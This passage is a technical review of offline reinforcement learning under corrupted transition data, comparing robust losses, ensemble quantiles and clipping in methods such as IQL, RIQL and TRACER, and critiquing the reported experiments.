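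### The Cauchy test and the Laplace loss

To test whether heavy tails cause harm, Guo and colleagues added noise to the Q-estimates of two otherwise identical agents during training. One agent got noise from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and the other got Gaussian noise. With Cauchy noise, the error in the Q-values kept growing and the final score was lower.

They describe both noises as having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, but a Cauchy distribution has neither a mean nor a standard deviation. If they used 10 as its scale parameter, about 6% of the draws would exceed 100 in absolute value, and a batch of 256 would contain one or two above 1,000. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 practically never reaches 100. The test would then have compared very large noise with moderate noise, so it could not isolate the effect of tail shape. A fairer choice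 would be Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 10. Its kurtosis is 9, close to what Guo and colleagues measured.

Their remedy starts from a model of the errors. It treats the unknown true value as following a Laplace distribution centred on the target, and also as following one centred on the current estimate. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If both have the same scale b, and x is the target minus the estimate, the loss is

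D(x) = exp(−|x|/b) + |x|/b − 1

For small x this is close to x²/(2b²), and for large x it is close to |x|/b − 1. It therefore behaves like a smooth version of the Huber loss, and the gradient from any single target never exceeds 1/b in magnitude. Guo and colleagues concede that a Laplace distribution is symmetric and not strictly heavy-tailed. Its kurtosis is 6, lower than nearly all the values they measured.

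They also prove that, for b above 1, one update with this loss introduces less bias than one with squared error. But the gradient of their loss is never larger than |x|/b², so the updates are simply smaller. Squared error with a lower learning rate would have much the same advantage.

The loss resists false targets better when b is small. With b = 1, the ten targets give an estimate of 79.4. But Guo and colleagues set b at each step to the standard deviation of the batch's errors divided by √2, so outliers raise b and weaken this resistance. In a large batch with 70% of targets at 80 and 30% at −400, b would be about 155 and the estimate about 2, which is better than the mean of −64 but far from 80. Their formula also adjusts b for kurtosis, but with 256 errors and a kurtosis of 9, the adjustment is only about 2%.

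Guo and colleagues tested the loss on clean data, not corrupted logs. Across nine locomotion datasets, it averaged 108.5, against 99.6 for the Huber loss and 93.9 for squared error. A Cauchy loss, under which a target's influence shrinks as its error grows, averaged only 45.3. Large errors in clean data evidently carry information the learner needs, so more resistance to outliers isn't always better.

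Kim and colleagues use the generalised Gaussian, a family of distributions with density proportional to exp(−(|x|/α)^β), where β controls how heavy the tails are. Their network predicts β for each state and action, while α stays at 1. A β of 2 gives a normal distribution, and a β of 1 gives a Laplace distribution. At β = 0.8 the kurtosis is about 8.6, close to most of Guo and colleagues' measurements.

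With α fixed, β sets the spread of the errors as well as the shape of their tails. The variance is 0.5 at β = 2 and 2 at β = 1, so a low predicted β may reflect errors that are large in general. The learned shapes therefore don't show whether the heaviness of the tails or the overall size of the errors matters more. Kim and colleagues report improvements over normal error models in several settings but note that the gains depend on the task.

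### Heavy tails in the policy

The policy may also have heavy tails. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* measures the kurtosis of 5,000 samples from policies trained for two million steps on Hopper's medium-replay data. IQL's policy had a kurtosis of about 0.3 without corruption and a higher one with corrupted data. RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's. The paper suggests that RIQL makes the Q-function's tails lighter but the policy's tails heavier.

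The figure of 0.3 is inconsistent with the paper's formula for kurtosis, which can't give less than 1. It is presumably excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3. In that case, the clean policy is nearly normal. It is also unclear what the samples were pooled over. If the policy is Gaussian, as in Kostrikov and colleagues' official IQL, its actions in any one state have a kurtosis of 3 regardless of the data. Heavy tails would then have to come from mixing different states or different parts of the action.

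In offline tests, the heaviness of the policy's tails doesn't track the damage from corruption. In Yang and colleagues' random-corruption tests on Hopper, RIQL had a heavier-tailed policy than IQL but scored higher whichever of the four elements was corrupted. The policy's tails are especially heavy under reward corruption, but random reward errors lowered IQL's score on Hopper far less than random next-state errors did.

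The paper is mainly about agents that continue learning online and sample their actions. In a small grid world, a policy trained on corrupted data took longer routes while exploring. The paper's method, RPEX, builds on PEX, which freezes the offline policy, trains a second policy beside it, and chooses between their suggested actions by Q-value. RPEX adds a term based on (Q − V)/π(a | s), which makes the agent less likely to choose actions that are both poor and improbable. RPEX scored about 13.6% higher than PEX alone.

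### An experiment that would separate cause from symptom

To test whether heavy tails cause the damage or are only a symptom of it, an experiment has to stop errors in V from feeding back into V's own targets. One way is to train V on the clean log, freeze it, and use it to compute the targets for the corrupted log. The learner would fit Q to these targets by squared error, then fit a second V that only the policy uses. False next states would still produce extrapolation errors, but those errors could no longer grow during training.

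In the same set-up, the experimenter can change the shape of the error distribution. For each altered record, they can compute the error as described above, replace it with another value, and add that value to the correct target.

| Targets for the altered records | What a low score would show |
|---|---|
| Frozen V at the false next state | Wrong targets do the damage without any collapse of V |
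| Correct target plus a normal draw, with the mean and variance that the errors have among similar records | The damage doesn't need heavy tails |
| Correct target plus the original error, shifted so that errors among similar records average zero | Scatter is enough, without a shift in the average |

If IQL scores well with the frozen V but collapses in ordinary training, the damage depends on feedback, and the tails after three million steps are at least partly a result of that feedback. If IQL scores badly with the original errors but well with errors drawn from a normal distribution, heavy tails are a cause of the damage.

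The normal draws might do nearly as much harm, because squared error fits an average, and the expected squared error of an average depends on the mean and variance of its terms, not on the shape of their tails. Heavy tails would mainly make very large misses more frequent, which matters most where a Q-value depends on few records. An improvement from the Huber loss wouldn't show that heavy tails cause the damage, because that loss limits the influence of large errors whether they are rare or common.

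A test that takes less compute could use existing runs. With random next-state errors, IQL did far worse on Hopper's medium-replay data than on its medium-expert data. If heavy-tailed targets explain the difference, the errors in the targets should be much lighter-tailed on the medium-expert data. If they are equally heavy-tailed on both datasets, another difference between the datasets, such as their size, is probably the cause.

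## Tests that change one part at a time: what each remedy recovers

RIQL changes three parts of IQL, so running both on the same corrupted data shows how much those changes recover together. Yang and colleagues made this comparison on the medium-replay datasets with 30% of next states altered. The table gives average scores over four seeds, with the spread between seeds after the ± sign.

| Task | Next-state errors | IQL | RIQL |
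|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | random | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 51.5 ± 8.1 |
| Walker2d | random | 17.7 ± 7.3 | 78.2 ± 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah | random | 36.7 ± 1.8 | 43.1 ± 0.2 |
| Hopper | worst case | 1.3 ± 1.1 | 65.7 ± 21.1 |
| Walker2d | worst case | −0.1 ± 0.1 | 60.6 ± 21.8 |
| HalfCheetah | worst case | 26.7 ± 0.7 | 35.8 ± 2.1 |

In three of the four comparisons on Hopper and Walker2d, IQL does about as well as a random policy, while RIQL scores above 50 in all four. RIQL gains only 6 to 9 points over IQL on HalfCheetah, where IQL had lost less. Doubling the random noise changes little, with RIQL scoring 45.8 on Hopper and 77.8 on Walker2d, against 0.9 and 12.0 for IQL. When the worst-case noise doubles, RIQL drops to 29.9 on Hopper but still scores 66.0 on Walker2d, while IQL scores below 2 on both.

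The worst-case spreads are large, at more than 21 points. If they are standard deviations, three runs near 72 and one near 28 would produce the Walker2d result. Even the poor run would be far better than IQL, so the improvement isn't in doubt. But someone who trains RIQL once could get a policy that scores less than half the average.

On these datasets the changes help most where IQL was weakest. Averaged over the three tasks, RIQL gains 39.0 points under random next-state errors, compared with 11.4 for rewards, 9.4 for actions and 5.8 for states. In the worst case it gains 44.7 points for next states and 22.8 for actions, the next largest gain.

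The order differs on other datasets. On medium-expert data, RIQL gains 13.1 points with wrong next states and 30.6 with wrong current states. On AntMaze, RIQL averages 36.6 against IQL's 18.1 with wrong next states, but its gain is larger with wrong rewards, where it averages 33.0 against 5.6. So RIQL doesn't only repair the damage from wrong next states, and a high RIQL score is not by itself evidence about heavy-tailed targets.

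### Removing one part of RIQL

Yang and colleagues first added only the Huber loss to IQL, which made it markedly more robust to wrong next states. They then removed one part at a time from the full RIQL on Walker2d and Hopper. In one set of runs, they corrupted 20% of each element independently, so about 59% of records had at least one error. Every removal lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most.

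Another set of tests corrupted one element of the transitions at a time, either states, actions, rewards or next states. Normalising the states helped against all four kinds of corruption. Taking a low quantile of the ensemble helped more when states or actions were wrong, and the Huber loss helped more when rewards or next states were wrong. These results appear in bar charts, without exact scores in the text. The pattern makes sense because the Huber loss acts on the target, which wrong rewards and next states distort, while a low quantile reduces the weight of a state-action pair that may be wrong.

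The reward result doesn't fit the heavy-tail explanation well, though, because wrong rewards hardly changed the pooled distribution of targets in Yang and colleagues' measurements. If the Huber loss worked by limiting the effect of heavy tails in that distribution, it should have helped little when rewards were wrong.

A likely reason is that the loss depends on each target's distance from its own estimate, not on the pooled distribution. A false reward of 30 barely stands out among values that range over hundreds, but it is a large error for a record whose target should have been within 1 or 2 of its estimate. The component test results are therefore better explained by large errors around each estimate than by the pooled tails that Yang and colleagues plotted.

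Normalisation is the least explained of the three parts. Yang and colleagues compute each coordinate's mean and standard deviation from the pooled states and next states, because either may be corrupted independently. The corruption hardly affects these statistics, so normalisation doesn't detect or remove false next states. Uniform noise of up to one standard deviation has a third of the data's variance and affects 30% of the next states, or 15% of the pooled values, which raises the estimated standard deviation by about 2.5%.

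Yang and colleagues suggest that normalisation keeps features with large values from dominating. The noise is also proportional to each coordinate's standard deviation, so in raw units the coordinates that vary most have the largest errors. A network without normalisation probably also responds most strongly to those coordinates. Normalisation makes the errors the same size in every coordinate. Adding normalisation alone to IQL raised its score in most settings, on both medium-replay and medium-expert data, although earlier work had found little benefit from it on clean data.

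### How the lower of two estimates drives values down

Wrong next states harm IQL less when it uses one Q-network instead of taking the lower estimate from two. On Hopper, the average Q-value kept falling during training with two networks but not with one.

A small calculation shows how the minimum can cause a fall without end. Suppose values have already dropped below zero and are large compared with the rewards. Suppose also that the two estimates scatter around their average with a standard deviation equal to a share x of the value's size. The lower estimate is then too low by 0.56x times that size, on average, so each backup multiplies the negative value by

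0.99 × (1 + 0.56x)

This factor exceeds 1 once x is above about 1.8%, so a 2% disagreement between two networks would be enough. IQL's upper expectile has the opposite effect, though, so the real threshold is probably higher.

While values are still positive, the same bias only shrinks them towards zero. If rewards are positive too, the minimum alone never takes a value below zero. False next states can, because the V-network's output at an unfamiliar state may be far too low. On this account, extrapolation first pushes some values below zero, and the minimum then lowers them further. That would explain why IQL's minimum does no such harm with wrong actions, where every next state in the log is genuine.

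RIQL's α and K control how strong the downward pull is. For independent, normally distributed estimates, the average penalty in units of σ, the standard deviation between networks, depends on the two settings as follows:

| Setting | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| K = 2, α = 0 (IQL's rule) | 0.56σ |
| K = 3, α = 0.1 | 0.68σ |
| K = 3, α = 0.25 | 0.42σ |
| K = 5, α = 0.1 | 0.90σ |
| K = 5, α = 0.25 | 0.50σ |
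| K = 3 or 5, α = 0.5 | none |

At α = 0.1, a larger ensemble K increases the penalty. Yang and colleagues found that K = 5 beat smaller values on Walker2d when all four elements had errors, while α mattered more than K on Hopper. In those mixed tests, α = 0.1 did best. When only the next states are wrong, they recommend an α of about 0.25 to avoid excessive pessimism.

They ended up using α = 0.5, the median of five networks, for wrong next states on Hopper, under both random and worst-case errors. On the locomotion tasks, they chose α = 0.5 only when next states were wrong. They also used the median of three networks in all four AntMaze tests with wrong next states. The search repeatedly selected settings with no downward pull in these tests, which is good support for the claim that the minimum does part of the damage.

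The penalty from taking the lower of two estimates can't explain all of the damage. On Walker2d, the chosen settings have an average penalty of 0.42σ (random errors) and 0.50σ (worst case), close to IQL's 0.56σ, but the worst-case score rose from −0.1 to 60.6. A single stray network affects the second-lowest of five estimates less than the lower of two, but the Huber loss and normalisation probably caused most of that improvement. In the removal tests, going back from the quantile to the lower of two estimates also reduced scores relatively little under wrong next states, as long as the Huber loss stayed in place. If the Huber loss keeps the networks from fitting extreme targets, they should disagree less, and taking the minimum would then lower the estimate less.

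### Tuning for a known kind of corruption

Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of K (3 or 5), α (0.1, 0.25 or 0.5) and the Huber parameter δ (0.1, 0.5, 1 or 3), and chose one for each pairing of task and corruption type. The 12 random-corruption results on medium-replay data use nine different combinations. IQL's settings were not searched and stayed at τ = 0.7 and β = 3 throughout.

Picking the best of 24 combinations also inflates the winner's score. If all 24 were equally good on Hopper with random next-state errors, and the final score came from the same runs used to pick the winner, luck would add about 8 points, given a spread of 8.1 over four seeds. In the worst-case tests on Hopper and Walker2d, it could add about 20. RIQL and IQL differ by 50 to 64 points in those tests, so luck doesn't explain the gaps, but it could explain most of the difference between RIQL and a close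 competitor.

In practice, someone with a corrupted log usually doesn't know which element is wrong. They also can't try 24 policies in a clean simulator and keep the best, because not having one is why they learn offline. They need a single setting, and the mixed tests point to K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1. Yang and colleagues chose the same setting for HalfCheetah with worst-case next-state errors, where RIQL scored 35.8 and IQL 26.7. There is no comparable result for Hopper, where they chose α = 0.5 and where α had more influence. The mixed setting gives a stronger downward pull than IQL's, which is the wrong direction if the next states are corrupted.

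The case for using a Gaussian policy with RIQL doesn't depend on the kind of corruption. Yang and colleagues report that RIQL is more stable and needs less tuning with this policy than with the deterministic one they used for most of their scores, although the deterministic policy can do better on average at high corruption rates.

Results from other groups suggest that RIQL's advantage is much smaller when errors are mixed. Yang, Wang and colleagues, who developed TRACER, corrupted all four elements at a rate of 30%. Across the three locomotion tasks, RIQL averaged 23.3 and IQL 20.8 under random errors. In the worst case, they averaged 17.3 and 15.7, and RIQL scored lower than IQL on Walker2d (9.2 against 16.6).

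One reason may be that the Huber loss needs most targets to be sound. If the errors fall independently, about 51% of the records have a wrong target because their reward or next state is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' mixed tests, with rates of 10% and 20%, the share was 19% and 36%, and RIQL beat every other method by a wide margin. Errors that are small or fall in both directions do less harm than this count implies, so this explanation is a guess. Settings that don't suit mixed corruption could also be responsible.

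Xu and Chen used the original code's settings to test RIQL with corrupted states, and with a mixture of corrupted states, actions and rewards. Under random errors, RIQL averaged 34.0 and IQL 34.5. In the worst case, RIQL scored 38.2 and IQL 22.5. Their tests did not include corrupted next states, so they do not affect the main result, but they suggest that RIQL's smaller gains elsewhere are fragile.

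### Which way the Huber parameter runs

The listed values of δ are also hard to interpret because the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper contradicts the formula in the main text. With that formula, a small δ brings the Huber loss close to the absolute error. But in the appendix, they write that a small δ makes the loss resemble squared error and a large one makes it resemble absolute error.

The experiments fit the appendix better:

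- In the mixed tests, RIQL with δ = 0.1 performed most like IQL, which uses squared error.
- For random state errors, the search chose δ = 0.1 on all three locomotion tasks, and the Huber loss contributed less there than it did with wrong rewards or next states. A nearly squared loss would have that result.
- For random reward errors, where the Huber loss contributed more, the search chose δ = 3 on two tasks and δ = 1 on the third.

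So the δ in the experiments probably runs opposite to the δ in the formula. It may be the inverse of the threshold, in which case the values 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 would mean thresholds of 10, 2, 1 and 0.33. The README for the code that Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) released lists the commands and the default corruption settings but doesn't explain δ, so only the training script can show which reading is correct.

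Yang, Wang and colleagues' later account of RIQL and *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* both repeat the formula from the main text. Anyone who implements that formula with the listed values may get a very different loss from the one that produced the scores. In the example of seven targets at 80 and three at −400, a threshold of 0.1 gives an estimate of 79.96, and a threshold of 10 gives 75.7.

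This confusion mostly doesn't affect the next-state results, because Yang and colleagues used a threshold of δ = 1, which is its own inverse, in five of the six locomotion tests with wrong next states. They used δ = 3 in the sixth, HalfCheetah with random errors.

### Target clipping remains a prediction

Yang and colleagues did not test target clipping, the simplest remedy, either alone or with the Huber loss, so their component tests can't show whether clipping would have been enough. The collapse on Hopper does suggest how clipping might perform.

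If rewards are never negative, raising every target below 0 to 0 prevents the average Q-value from diverging downwards. But if most targets end up at 0, Q and V are nearly equal everywhere, so the advantages are close to zero and IQL imitates all recorded actions about equally. It then becomes behavioural cloning, which scores 19.5 on Hopper's medium-replay data. That would be much better than IQL's 1.3 but still far below RIQL's 51.5.

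To do better, clipping would have to stop the collapse early enough for the values to keep ranking actions correctly. It might, because the runaway in the calculation above starts only after values go negative, which a floor at 0 would prevent. Running IQL with and without clipping, under both squared and Huber losses, would distinguish these outcomes in four sets of runs. If IQL with clipping and squared loss performed nearly as well as RIQL, the main problem would be impossible values, and the shape of the tails would matter much less.

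### Later methods on wrong next states

Several later methods claim to improve on RIQL. The table averages the three medium-replay tasks and counts only wrong next states.

| Method | Random errors | Worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| RIQL | 57.6 | 54.0 |
| TRACER | 56.5 | 53.8 |
| UWMSG, run by Yang and colleagues | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| UWMSG, run by Yang, Wang and colleagues | 3.1 | 2.5 |
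| Decision Transformer | 51.1 | 50.2 |

TRACER is the method most similar to RIQL. It keeps RIQL's Huber loss, ensemble quantile and weighted imitation, but learns a distribution of returns for each state and action instead of a single average. It also trains extra networks to predict the recorded state, action and reward from that distribution, and gives less weight to records whose distribution has high entropy, meaning it is widely spread.

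Yang, Wang and colleagues report large improvements for TRACER over RIQL when all four elements are wrong, with an average of 28.5 against 23.3 under random errors. When only the next states are wrong, TRACER does not improve on RIQL overall. It scores higher on HalfCheetah and lower on Hopper under both random and worst-case errors. On Walker2d it scores slightly lower under random errors and slightly higher under worst-case errors. Its worst-case scores on Walker2d still have a spread of 16.5 points, so it has not solved RIQL's instability there.

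TRACER's design may explain this. Its extra networks predict states, actions and rewards but not next states, which Yang, Wang and colleagues left out because including them would have changed the model's inputs. A corrupted next state therefore enters TRACER through the target, much as it does in RIQL.

The entropy weights could still help if false next states widen the learned distributions. To test this, Yang, Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 altered and 32 clean records and counted how often the altered ones had higher average entropy. The share rose during training, though it fluctuated a lot. They corrupted all four elements in this test, so it is not known how well entropy identifies records in which only the next state is corrupted.

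UWMSG, which adds uncertainty weights to the ensemble method MSG, helps little with wrong next states. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the weights raised MSG's average there only from 7.2 to 9.6, compared with 20.3 to 55.6 with wrong rewards. The researchers suspect that UWMSG's explicit estimate of uncertainty is unstable. Even with a stable estimate, disagreement between the networks would be a poor warning sign if a record with a false next state also made them agree on a false value.

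The Decision Transformer, which doesn't bootstrap, has no special protection against data errors, yet it comes within 7 points of RIQL under random errors and within 4 in the worst case. On Hopper with random errors, it scores 65.2 to RIQL's 51.5. The comparison isn't exact, because the Decision Transformer's data has errors in trajectories rather than in separate records.

Xu and colleagues built the Robust Decision Transformer on the Decision Transformer. During training, they randomly drop parts of the embedded inputs so the model can't rely too heavily on any one part. They also give less weight to recorded values that are likely to be wrong and gradually replace suspect entries in the log. They report better results than earlier methods on locomotion, kitchen and hand-manipulation tasks. Because they corrupt whole trajectories, none of their scores isolates the effect of wrong next states,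 and the gain over RIQL could come from handling wrong inputs better.

Another option is to repair the log before training. Xu and Chen describe ADG, a 2025 method that recovers the clean data with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. They consider it promising but note that it adds a substantial step before training, and they give no scores for it. Such a method has an obvious use against false next states, because the rest of the record is still correct and limits what the true next state could have been.

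Xu and Chen's method changes only how the networks learn, by applying sharpness-aware minimisation to V alone. This technique moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. It favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. In a test on HalfCheetah with random state errors, applying it to V raised RIQL's score, while applying it to the policy or Q alone lowered the score.

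With the new optimiser, IQL improved in all 12 settings. Its average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random errors and from 22.5 to 36.0 in the worst case. RIQL improved in eight of the 12. When both methods used it, IQL beat RIQL under random errors, 44.4 to 39.5. The experiments used three seeds and set ρ separately for each task, with values from 0.1 to 1, so some of the gain may again come from tuning.

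Xu and Chen did not corrupt next states, and *Drift Q-Learning* only randomises actions during data collection. In those tests, its method was the strongest at every noise level on the cube-moving task, but only at the highest level on the maze task. Sharpness-aware training is the more interesting candidate for wrong next states because it acts on V, whose output at unfamiliar states is used directly in the targets. A V-network that is less sensitive to changes in its weights may also extrapolate less wildly. This is only a hypothesis, but it would take little work to test, since the method keeps IQL's losses and replaces one optimiser.

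## Tests on clean data: what the remedies cost

Users of an old log often can't tell whether its next states are corrupted, so a remedy also has to work on clean data. Robust estimators reduce the influence of unusual targets, even when those targets are correct.

Suppose an action yields a reward of 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. In ten clean records, we would expect nine targets of 0 and one of 100, and the correct value is their mean, 10.

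| Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10 |
| Mean after clipping to [0, 100] | 10 |
| Huber, δ = 10 | 1.1 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 0.11 |
| Median | 0 |
| 30% trimmed mean | 0 |

The Huber estimate reaches 10 only when the threshold δ is at least 90. On the corrupted targets from the theory sections (seven at 80 and three at −400), a threshold of 90 gives 41.4 and a threshold of 1 gives 79.6, so no single threshold does well on both sets.

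The error matters if it changes which action looks best. If another action in the same state always pays 5, the risky action has twice the expected return, but a learner with δ = 1 values it at 0.11 and will imitate the safe one.

No estimator can distinguish a true 100 from a false one using only the ten numbers, as with the lower bounds in the theory sections. Clipping gives the right answer here because it uses the outside knowledge that 100 is a possible value.

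### Where the bias appears

The bias arises only when outcomes for the same state and action vary lopsidedly, so that most of them lie on one side of the mean. Logs of medical treatments or sales offers probably have this property, since either may succeed only occasionally and for reasons that the recorded state doesn't capture.

Simulated robot tasks mostly lack random transitions. In the locomotion and maze tasks, the simulator computes the next state from the current state and action alone, so for a fixed V, all clean targets for one state-action pair are equal, and the mean, median and Huber estimate agree. Rare rewards alone don't change this. AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, but the state and action determine whether a move reaches it.

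Some of the bias could still enter through the network, which averages over neighbouring records. Suppose nine of ten similar Hopper records have a target of 80, and the tenth, in which the robot falls, has a target of 1. If the network can't distinguish the ten, the mean is 72.1 and the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is 79.9, so the fall barely affects the Huber estimate. A network that can distinguish the fall from the other records will learn both values correctly.

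RIQL's good scores on clean D4RL data are therefore weak evidence that its loss is harmless elsewhere. A natural test would replace some recorded next states with genuine random outcomes, for instance by making the simulated robot occasionally slip or get pushed, and compare the losses on that clean data.

### Average errors and single-record errors

The bias depends on where the robust loss is applied. In *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, Patterson, Liao and White (2022) distinguish the error of a single record, r + γV(s') − V(s), from the Bellman error, which is the average of that error over all next states the environment allows.

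In a table with one entry per state, a Huber loss on the Bellman error, which is the average of the record errors, causes no bias. In the example above, a value of 10 gives nine record errors of −10 and one of 90. These average to zero, so a squared, Huber or absolute loss on that average is zero at 10. A Huber loss on each record error instead pulls the estimate to 0.11. RIQL and most deep reinforcement learning programs with a Huber loss apply it to the record errors. Patterson and colleagues describe where such an update settles, when V also changes, as an open question.

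The unbiased version also loses the protection against individual false records. With seven targets at 80 and three at −400, the average error is zero at −64, so a Huber loss on the average error is also zero at that wrong value. The loss still limits the influence of whole states with large average errors, which matters when several states share parameters.

The Huber loss of the average error is also harder to compute, because an unbiased gradient needs two independent next states from the same state, and a log of continuous states rarely has them. Patterson and colleagues train a second function, h(s), to predict the average error, and clip its output to between −τ and τ, where τ is the Huber threshold. This works because the Huber loss of an average error x equals the largest value of 2xh − h² over h in that range. Since h learns by ordinary squared error, false next states would shift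 it as they shift any mean.

Patterson and colleagues' experiments use clean data and involve no offline learning. In the first group, they computed the best solution under each loss for small problems in which linear features force different states to share values. On a two-state problem, the squared loss gave a solution about 20 times worse than the Huber loss did. On two random walks with ordinary returns, the squared loss was slightly better. But when h used the same features as V, the two losses gave identical solutions, and the paper proves that this always holds. They conclude that in that case the Huber loss mainly helps during learning.

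The second group tested control in five small environments with 100 runs each. QRC-Huber, their method with clipped h, was among the best in all five. QRC, the same method with squared error, did poorly in Cliff World, where a wrong step carries a penalty of 1,000 and the squared error uses the network's capacity to fit that large value. On MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games, QRC-Huber scored 0.53, QRC 0.47 and DQN 0.36. DQN, the standard deep Q-learning method, clips the error on each record, but it differs from the other two in more than its loss, so only the comparison between QRC-Huber and QRC isolates the effect of the loss.

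Patterson and colleagues also found a drawback in Mountain Car, where thresholds below 2 split the runs of both QRC-Huber and DQN into good and bad groups. The right threshold depends on the size of the errors, and therefore on the scale of the rewards, which differs from task to task.

### RIQL without corruption

Yang and colleagues plotted Walker2d scores at corruption rates from 0 to 0.5, so the left edge of each plot shows the clean case. Across all three locomotion tasks, RIQL averages 60.0 under random corruption, which they report as 17.0% below its clean score, so its clean score should be roughly 60.0/0.83 = 72.3. The worst-case results provide a second estimate.

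| Method | Clean score implied by random-corruption results | Clean score implied by worst-case results |
|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| IQL | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| Behavioural cloning | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| CQL | 61.5 | 80.1 |

The two estimates in each row should match. They agree closely for RIQL and behavioural cloning but are 19 points apart for CQL, so some of the percentages must come from a different calculation or contain an error. The IQL figures are probably right to within a few points.

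On these numbers, RIQL scores 9 to 11 points higher than IQL on clean data. The gain might come from any of its three changes, but the Huber loss and the ensemble are likelier sources, because normalising the states showed little benefit on clean data in earlier work. Running the component tests on clean data would show how much each change contributes.

The comparison also depends on how good the IQL baseline is. Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024), in *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, report clean IQL scores of 45.2 on HalfCheetah, 82.0 on Walker2d and 95.9 on Hopper for the same medium-replay datasets. These average 74.4, slightly above the clean score implied for RIQL. Tarasov and colleagues searched for settings on four seeds and evaluated them on ten others, while Yang and colleagues kept IQL's settings fixed.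 The policies may also differ.

RIQL's advantage on clean data may therefore be only over a weak version of IQL. If so, RIQL would perform about as well as a good IQL on clean data, which is still a fair result for a method that gains so much under corruption. A user who wants RIQL as protection against possible corruption would also have to run it with settings chosen for corrupted data, such as δ = 1 with a median of five networks, and the implied average doesn't show how well those settings work on clean data.

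### Huber loss against squared error

The wider evidence on Huber loss versus squared error is mixed. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) compared them in DQN, which had used the Huber loss since its introduction. With the Adam optimiser, squared error did much better on all four small control tasks and all five MinAtar games. On 60 full Atari games, Adam with squared error beat the older combination of RMSProp and Huber on the great majority. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error.

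Bias from random outcomes can't fully explain why the Huber loss did worse. CartPole, one of the four control tasks, has deterministic physics, so its clean targets don't vary with random outcomes. The Huber loss may also slow learning, because it limits the gradient and large corrections therefore take many updates. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which probably removes some of the instability that the Huber loss was meant to prevent. Atari programs usually clip rewards, which leaves fewer extreme targets to guard against.

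*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) did not reproduce the advantage of squared error in tests on Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN. In 2026 tests of LAROO on simulated robots, the Huber loss scored about 6 points higher on average than squared error when training on clean logs was followed by online training.

These results are compatible if the threshold's effect depends on the scale of the values. With clipped rewards, ordinary errors are small and the threshold rarely has any effect except to slow learning. In locomotion tasks, values run into the hundreds, and bootstrapping through uncertain estimates produces large errors even on clean data. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in algorithm, optimiser and type of action. IQL trains with Adam on locomotion data, so both sets of results apply to it in part, and neither is conclusive.

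### Learning values by classification

A newer alternative to squared error avoids the bias differently. The network outputs a probability for each of m bins covering values from v_min to v_max, and its estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bin values. Training turns each target into a narrow distribution over neighbouring bins and minimises the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports large improvements from this change in several kinds of value-based reinforcement learning, and attributes them to better internal representations and better handling of noisy and shifting targets.

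The cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the average of the target distributions. For the nine targets of 0 and one of 100, with bins from 0 to 100, the network should put about 90% of its probability near 0 and 10% near 100. Its estimate is then about 10, the mean of the targets, so the rare good outcome keeps its full weight.

False targets keep their weight for the same reason, except that the bins can't represent values outside their range. With seven targets at 80 and three at −400, the false ones fall in the lowest bin and the estimate is about 56, as with clipping. Classification also limits the gradient from each record, which should make training more stable, but it doesn't remove a shift in the average.

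Replacing squared error with a classification loss can substantially reduce IQL's performance on clean data. Tarasov and colleagues tested this replacement in IQL, ReBRAC and LB-SAC, using 101 bins and the recommended width for the target distributions. ReBRAC adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to recorded actions, and LB-SAC uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of Q-networks. The averages cover 18 locomotion datasets.

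| Method | Squared error | Classification | Classification with tuned bins and width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| IQL | 74.1 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
| LB-SAC | 74.9 | 57.8 | 69.6 |

On the three medium-replay datasets used in the corruption tests, IQL's average score falls from 74.4 to 56.2, and tuning the classification settings raises it only to 63.5. Most of the remaining loss is on Hopper, where the score is 67.2 after tuning, down from 95.9, while Walker2d recovers fully. Searching over IQL's own settings instead hardly helps, giving an overall average of 62.0.

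The algorithms differed more on AntMaze. With classification, IQL's scores on the two medium mazes dropped from about 74 to below 1. ReBRAC improved in the same mazes, and its score in one large maze rose from 60.4 to 85.9 because bounding the value estimates stopped its Q-function from diverging. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that ReBRAC tolerates the change because it relies on a policy penalty to stay close to the data, whereas IQL and LB-SAC rely on the values themselves. IQL's policy weights depend on small differences between Q and V, so even modest distortions in Q could do harm, although these experiments do not test this directly. Classification did raise IQL's scores on one set of hand-manipulation tasks.

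These results are also the closest available test of target clipping, because the bins limit the range of the estimates. The test is imperfect because classification also changes the loss and the network's output.

### Clipping bounds that are too loose or too tight

Clipping does no harm on clean data only if the bounds contain all the true values. Bounds that are too tight shrink the contribution of the rare reward. Clipping the nine zeros and the single 100 to a maximum of 50 gives a mean of 5 instead of 10. In states whose true values all lie above the upper bound, the advantages vanish, as they do when a lower bound of 0 clips most targets. The states above the upper bound are the best ones, where the ranking of actions matters for a strong policy.

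Bounds that are too loose do no harm on clean data but give less protection against corrupted data. Bounds of −100 and 100 clip the three false targets from −400 to −100, which gives a mean of 26, compared with 56 for bounds of 0 and 100.

The clipping bounds also have to change when the reward does. IQL's usual AntMaze set-up subtracts 1 from every reward, so at γ = 0.99 the values lie between −100 and 0. Clipping to the range 0 to 100 would then set every target to 0, and the agent would learn nothing.

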